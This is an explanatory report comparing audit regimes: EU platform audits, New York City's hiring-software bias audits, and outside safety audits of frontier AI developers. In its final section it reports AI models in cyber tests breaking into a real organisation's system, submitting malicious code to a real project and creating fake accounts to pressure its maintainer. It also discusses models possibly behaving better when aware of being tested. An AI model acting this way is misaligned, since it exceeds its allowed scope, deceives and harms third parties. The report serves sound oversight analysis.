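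The reports also show how companies interpret their duties. Holznagel learned from the Facebook audit that Meta interprets a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. A regulator that considers this too slow can now challenge a specific number. In its response to its own audit, X had to put its refusal to follow FTI's recommendations in writing, so if the Commission eventually finds X in breach on systemic risks, the company will find it hard to claim that nobody had warned it.

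So far the audits have been more useful as records of facts than as verdicts. The Commission could improve them by telling auditors to report their findings even on duties under investigation, and to describe each test in enough detail for others to repeat it. Holznagel and Albert both found the reports vague about testing. The Commission could also publish clearer criteria for assessing systemic risks, as it has done for the protection of minors.

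### When will ChatGPT have its first audit?

The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains that OpenAI therefore has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. OpenAI will then have to hire an auditor under Article 37, as Google does for its search engine.

The Commission hasn't announced a date for OpenAI's first audit, but earlier audits suggest one. X's duties began on 28 August 2023, FTI finished its audit almost exactly a year later, and the reports had to be published by late November 2024. On the same schedule, OpenAI's first audit would be finished around January 2028 and published by about April 2028. OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT's systemic risks is due when its duties start, but OpenAI doesn't have to publish the assessment until it publishes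 the audit. The public may therefore wait more than a year to read it, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models it describes.

The audit will cover OpenAI's duties under the Digital Services Act, such as assessing whether ChatGPT spreads illegal content or harms its users' mental health. It won't be a general examination of OpenAI's models or how the company develops them. But the auditor will have a legal right of access to relevant data and premises, which no outside evaluator has under the AI Act's voluntary code. How much the auditor uses this access may depend on whether it follows the big audit firms in refusing to give assurance on algorithms. Such a refusal would leave less to audit at ChatGPT than at a social network, where auditors can still check matters such as complaint handling, because almost everything ChatGPT tells its users comes from an algorithm.

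## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring software?

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use covered hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year and to post a summary of the results on their own websites. Employers don't have to send the audits to anyone, whereas large platforms must send theirs to the European Commission. The theory was that applicants would read the summaries and avoid biased employers, who would then demand fairer tools. After two delays, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

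### What employers have to do

The law applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants, or employees up for promotion, if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) says software meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview is therefore exempt. Two employers can use the same product while the law covers only one of them, and each decides for itself whether it is covered.

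An auditor counts as independent if it had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, doesn't work for the employer or the vendor, and has no significant financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors, according to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The employer can choose and pay the auditor, as platforms do in the EU.

The published summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio. It must also include the number of applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. Employers must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, but don't have to offer them another way to apply.

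*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the penalties at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day and notes that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. If it means one tool, an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year for each tool.

### Calculating an impact ratio

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. US agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths guideline. A low ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

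Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. One worked example in the department's rule is an audit of a "culture fit" score in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, and an employer could publish that result and still comply with Local Law 144.

Auditors have to calculate ratios for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for every combination of the two, which makes 23 in a full audit. Some of these groups are tiny. In another of the department's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so in this example they could omit the only ratio below 0.8, though they would still have to publish the group's size and selection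 rate. The exemption makes statistical sense, but Wright and colleagues found that it removed 20% of the ratios from the audits they read, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

Tools that give scores need a different calculation, because there may be no selection to count. The auditor works out what share of each group scored above the median for all applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did. The published audit would show a ratio of 1.0, which means no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

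### What pooled data can hide

Several employers that use the same tool can combine their data and rely on a single audit. Suppose two employers do this:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.5 (women) |
| Employer B | 5 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.5 (men) |
| Pooled | 15 of 200 | 15 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both employers can post the pooled ratio of 1.0, even though each selects one sex at half the rate of the other. With numbers this small, either gap could be due to chance, but the pooled ratio would still be 1.0 if each employer had 100 times as many applicants.

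An employer can rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed some of its own or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution, and the employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. They think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all posted results from the same underlying analyses of HireVue's tools.

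Allowing pooling makes sense because a small employer may have too few applicants for an auditor to detect even a large gap. But the law could also require each employer to publish its own figures next to the pooled ones, which would take almost no extra work because the auditor already has those figures.

### How many employers complied?

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits the way a determined applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers confirmed that the students had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

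The 95% of these employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. They may not use such a tool, may have decided that their tool is exempt, or may have hidden the audit somewhere the students didn't look. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers email to applicants. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

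Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and, by November 2024, had found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted a report. The law requires a new audit every year for as long as the employer uses the tool, but of the 25 reports they found from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024.

Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. Most of the difference probably arises because the first study counted individual ratios and the second counted whole audits. If each of the 23 ratios in a full audit had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, 42% of audits would contain at least one.

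The published audits may also be the most favorable ones. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Wright and colleagues, who drew on the same interviews, report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. Some auditors also thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths guideline.

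### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department struggled to identify violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted a bias audit.

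RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one. These instances are unproven, but the gap suggests the department could have found many more without new powers.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI is one of the busiest auditors under the law, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

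Since then the department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how such tools affect employees. But as of early December 2026, the department doesn't appear to have announced any penalties under Local Law 144.

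### Why did the law achieve so little?

Employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them probably weakened it the most. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a covered tool. An employer doesn't have to explain to anyone why it considers itself exempt. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. A more modest fix would require employers to file a short statement of which tools they use and why any are exempt. An inspector could then check the statement, and filing a false one would itself be a violation.

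The department also relied on complaints, which work poorly for enforcing this law. The department asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which applicants can't know if the employer never disclosed the tool. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published, and they say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but it is discussing consumer protection law, so it's unclear how far this power would help with hiring tools.

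Weak enforcement made it safer for employers with bad results not to publish them. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while withholding it risks only a fine that no employer seems to have received. A federal case has become less likely since the EEOC told its staff to close disparate impact investigations, but applicants can still sue, as the plaintiffs in the Workday case have done.

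Better enforcement would produce more audits, but not necessarily more informative ones. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, and another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If those 40 were all women, the true ratio would be 0.64 if the tool rejected them all and 1.21 if it selected them all. Under extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants resemble the others in sex and race, the figure is still 28%.

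The department forbids auditors to guess applicants' sex or race, but Groves and colleagues found that some auditors inferred it from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women.

If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, for which the department has set no requirements. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so readers can't learn from that audit how the tool treats real people.

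Auditors with plenty of real data can still choose which part of it to use. One told Groves and colleagues that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do so. Vendors hold much of the data but have no duty to share it, and some auditors had to press them hard to get any. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

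The required measures are also narrow. Auditors don't have to check for bias by age or disability, so a compliant audit of Workday's software could have ignored the age discrimination the plaintiffs allege. They don't have to report whether the tool makes more errors for some groups than others, or whether other employers' tools reject the same applicants.

### The case for the law

One expert told Groves and colleagues that the law was "the first pancake", because the first is always awful but the later ones depend on it. There was hardly any market for independent bias audits when the law passed, but Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 firms doing them by late 2024. Some auditors said the work had prompted clients to keep proper records and discuss their use of AI for the first time. At least one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using this kind of hiring software for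 jobs in the city.

These benefits are real but hard to value. Two people interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that advising companies more broadly on responsible AI use paid better than just helping them conduct an audit, so part of the new market is for consultancy. An employer that stops using its software goes back to human recruiters, who may be more biased and whom nobody has to audit.

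The public record is a stronger argument for the law. Researchers could expose the random scores, missing data and duplicated results only because employers had to publish something. Workday's internal bias tests may be far better than these audits, but the people suing it can't read them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit audits to the enforcement agency in a standard format, and that the agency keep them in one public place. They found employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erases the old audit unless someone has saved a copy.

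### Colorado and Illinois

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covers AI in lending, housing and other important decisions as well as hiring. It requires developers and the companies that use their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies that use the systems must assess them every year and explain unfavorable decisions to the people affected. The state attorney general can demand the assessments, but the law doesn't require an independent auditor or published impact ratios. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026 and may have since changed the requirements described here.

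Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in these decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

Colorado's 2024 law and the Illinois law both tie their AI rules to a duty not to discriminate. New York City already bans discrimination in hiring, but the Commission on Human Rights enforces that ban. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checks only whether employers have done the audit and given notice, and refers claims of discrimination to the commission. If employers also had to send every audit to the commission, an audit showing an impact ratio of 0.6 would at least reach an agency that could investigate it.

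## How are outside audits being introduced for the most advanced AI developers?

Six companies have promised the White House that each will hire a safety auditor by 31 December 2026. New York State's new law on frontier AI doesn't require the developers of the most capable models to hire one, although New York City requires employers to hire a bias auditor. How much the safety auditors find will depend partly on whether they examine a single model or the whole company.

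### What an audit of one model can miss

In January 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's computer system during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. An auditor examining only the version customers use would have had no reason to look at this incident.

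Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the January incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of earlier tests and disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. In August, it found the January incident in transcripts that the search had missed and that it was gathering to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the incident itself, but it did so while preparing for an outside review, which is some evidence that such reviews help even before they start.

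Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which also covers unreleased models, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that don't behave as intended) is more likely to come from internal use than from customers' use. If that is right, a product audit examines the less dangerous use. The report includes a review of its reasoning by Claude, but this is not an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

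Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a correct finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. They warn about untested internal models, changed settings and poorly guarded weights, and also that safe parts can combine into an unsafe system. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat but still help someone who spreads the work over several chats, or who uses it in an agent that takes long chains of actions. The error can also make a company look worse than it is, because strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

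They therefore want auditors to examine three things together: the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware, and the company's governance. A company that can't account for its own computing power either doesn't fully understand what it is doing or is hiding something. Governance includes who decides on a release and what pressure they are under. A safety team may have to narrow its tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date, and tests of the finished model won't reveal this.

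The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI or caused no very significant harm. This test is limited because a public database won't contain many of the internal failures that the proposal is meant to catch.

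Their eight design principles include stated assurance levels, deep but secure access, continuous monitoring and independent experts. The other four are more about how to run an audit:

- cover all four kinds of risk
- judge the company as a whole
- let auditors choose their own measures, and let the company correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions
- report in a standard format, with the full version going to the board and sometimes to regulators, and a redacted one to the public

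A single audit could still focus on one area if other audits covered the rest. Auditors would judge each company partly against its own safety policies, so where no law or agreed standard applies, a company that promises little would find it easier to pass.

### What outside evaluators get today

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access any customer has. Developers gave a few of them early versions or confidential information, usually under contracts the public couldn't read. Developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluations, and some announced that outsiders had tested a model without naming the testers. Most assessments were done only once, and companies often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back.

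METR and Apollo Research have had deeper access than most, but METR's pilot covered only one month at each company, and its investigation at OpenAI took six days. The companies in the pilot could redact METR's report but not veto it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its own reports, but Country News notes that it gets access to models only under voluntary agreements with developers. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has uncovered safety problems that developers fixed before release.

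*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Only American organisations vetted the model. A month earlier, AISI had published an embarrassing report about the model's predecessor, but nothing shows that the two events were connected. Anthropic may have bypassed AISI because it was offering the model only to American organisations at the time, while working with the US government to widen access after a temporary export ban on earlier models. AISI later got to test Mythos 5.2 before its release. Still, an evaluator that needs a developer's permission can't be sure that the developer won't respond to a critical report by denying it access to the next model.

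### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking ability in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to the report, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, giving them internet access and turning off some safety filters, to learn what they can do.

In 9 of 43 runs of a UK AISI cyber exercise, an AI model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) found that no harm resulted. If AISI had run the exercise only three times, there would have been about an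 even chance that the model stayed within the exercise every time.

Other developers' models have similar problems. Country News reports that an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol also took unauthorised actions during the tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation and found similar results in models from several companies.

AISI's own choices contributed. Its technical report lists five possible factors, one of which, Pinsent Masons notes, was that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. But clearer instructions might not have helped much, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked, that real people would be harmed.

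Anthropic published its response on 23 October, the same day as AISI's analysis, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of better training or just because they were more aware of being tested. The cause matters because better training should also improve behaviour in real use. Outsiders know about the disagreement only because AISI could publish its own view, and if the test had been confidential, they might have heard only Anthropic's.

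The July test measured an ability and didn't check the model or the company against a criterion, so it was not an audit. AISI also can't fine a developer or stop a release. The most definite changes so far are to AISI's own methods. It no longer leaves internet access on by default, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls. AISI has also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

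The test showed that a capable model may ignore the limits of its task, and that evaluators can endanger the public while looking for such behaviour. AISI is a government body, but a private evaluator can make the same kind of mistake. All four incidents that Anthropic separately disclosed happened in tests built by one outside partner. Rules for auditors should therefore cover how they contain the models they test.

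### The White House accord

A draft US executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House scrapped it in May 2026, according to The Next Web. The order that President Trump signed in June asks companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release. It gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

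On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a further voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the dates below, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

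| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members check whether it is keeping to the accord |

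Under these deadlines, the auditor may start a month before there are any standards to audit against. The standards are also "internal", and if each company writes its own, the auditor may end up checking whether the company follows rules it set for itself. EY's audit of Facebook, for example, used Meta's own definitions.

The auditor's scope seems narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues propose. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a commitment that the auditor will "monitor model safety". The controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". That would cover incidents like the one in July, but the quoted commitments don't include protecting a model's weights from theft or examining how executives decide to release it.

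Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that it also doesn't define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but the criticism is correct. A company could keep its promise by commissioning months of work with access to its internal models, or by paying for a narrow check by the firm that helped design its controls.

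None of the five dated commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government. There is no penalty for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The Reuters report doesn't name an auditor for any of the six companies, and none appears to have announced one by early December.

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, made similar voluntary commitments to President Biden. Some called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller observed at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six that signed the new accord.

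The dates are still an improvement, because from 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are. The board committees would also give the auditors someone with authority to report to, though a committee of a company's own directors is a weak substitute for a regulator. The companies could easily make the promise much more credible by publishing each auditor's name, fee arrangement and terms of engagement.

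### What binding laws would add

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, and members of Congress have put forward three major proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the federal ones:

| Measure | Status | Main check on developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure |
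| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in Congress | Evaluations under a new federal regulator, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Evaluations under a new federal regulator, which must approve advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

As enacted, neither state law requires an outside audit. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must disclose the extent to which outsiders helped assess its risks. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, a risk that a law covering only products would miss. But the developers write these summaries themselves. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have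 required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it.

The RAISE Act also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Brundage and colleagues judged that the two state laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms such as dependence on chatbots.

SB 53 could still make a voluntary promise to be audited enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that violates its published framework. If a company wrote its White House promise into that framework, California could penalise it for not hiring an auditor, though the company could avoid this by leaving the promise out.

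The accord includes a commitment to outside audits but has no legal force, and the two state laws, which are binding, require only disclosure. Outside evaluation in the EU also depends on a voluntary code.

The three federal proposals would rely more on the government. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Developers would gain the least from delay under the MONITOR Act, because they couldn't sell a model until the regulator had approved it. The SAFE AI Act is probably the best suited to risks from internal use, since evaluators inside a company could see models that it never sells. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, including attacks like the one on the software maintainer if they did harm.

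### Private auditors or government evaluators?

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and retain enough experts and to keep up with new kinds of models. They also worry about concentrating too much power over AI in one institution. A government that writes the rules, enforces them and buys the technology for its armed forces would have a lot of influence over developers even without doing the audits.

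The argument about expertise is weaker for frontier AI than for most other auditing. New York City has thousands of employers that might use hiring software, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a government wouldn't need a large workforce to examine them. AISI has also shown that a public body can find serious problems and analyse them in depth. Specialists are scarce, but private auditors have to recruit from the same small group.

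Government evaluators don't depend on developers for fees, but other interests can still influence them. Anthropic developed one of its access schemes for Mythos 5.1 in partnership with the US government, according to Jones. An evaluator in the Commerce Department might hesitate to block a model that other officials wanted to use, or come under pressure to be harsh on a company that had fallen out with the administration. In either case, private auditors could provide a useful second opinion if they could publish it.

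The government's legal power is a better reason to involve it. When the Commerce Department was concerned that users could bypass the safeguards on earlier Mythos models, the administration banned the models' export. A private auditor with the same concerns could only have reported them or resigned. Brundage and colleagues accept that governments should set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

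The best arrangement is probably for private auditors to do most of the lengthy work inside companies, and for a public body to have the right to enter, repeat any test and stop a release. AISI doesn't have those rights, so it depends on developers' goodwill much as METR does. The SAFE AI Act would give American evaluators a place inside the companies, but most of its measures wouldn't start until 18 months after Congress passed it.
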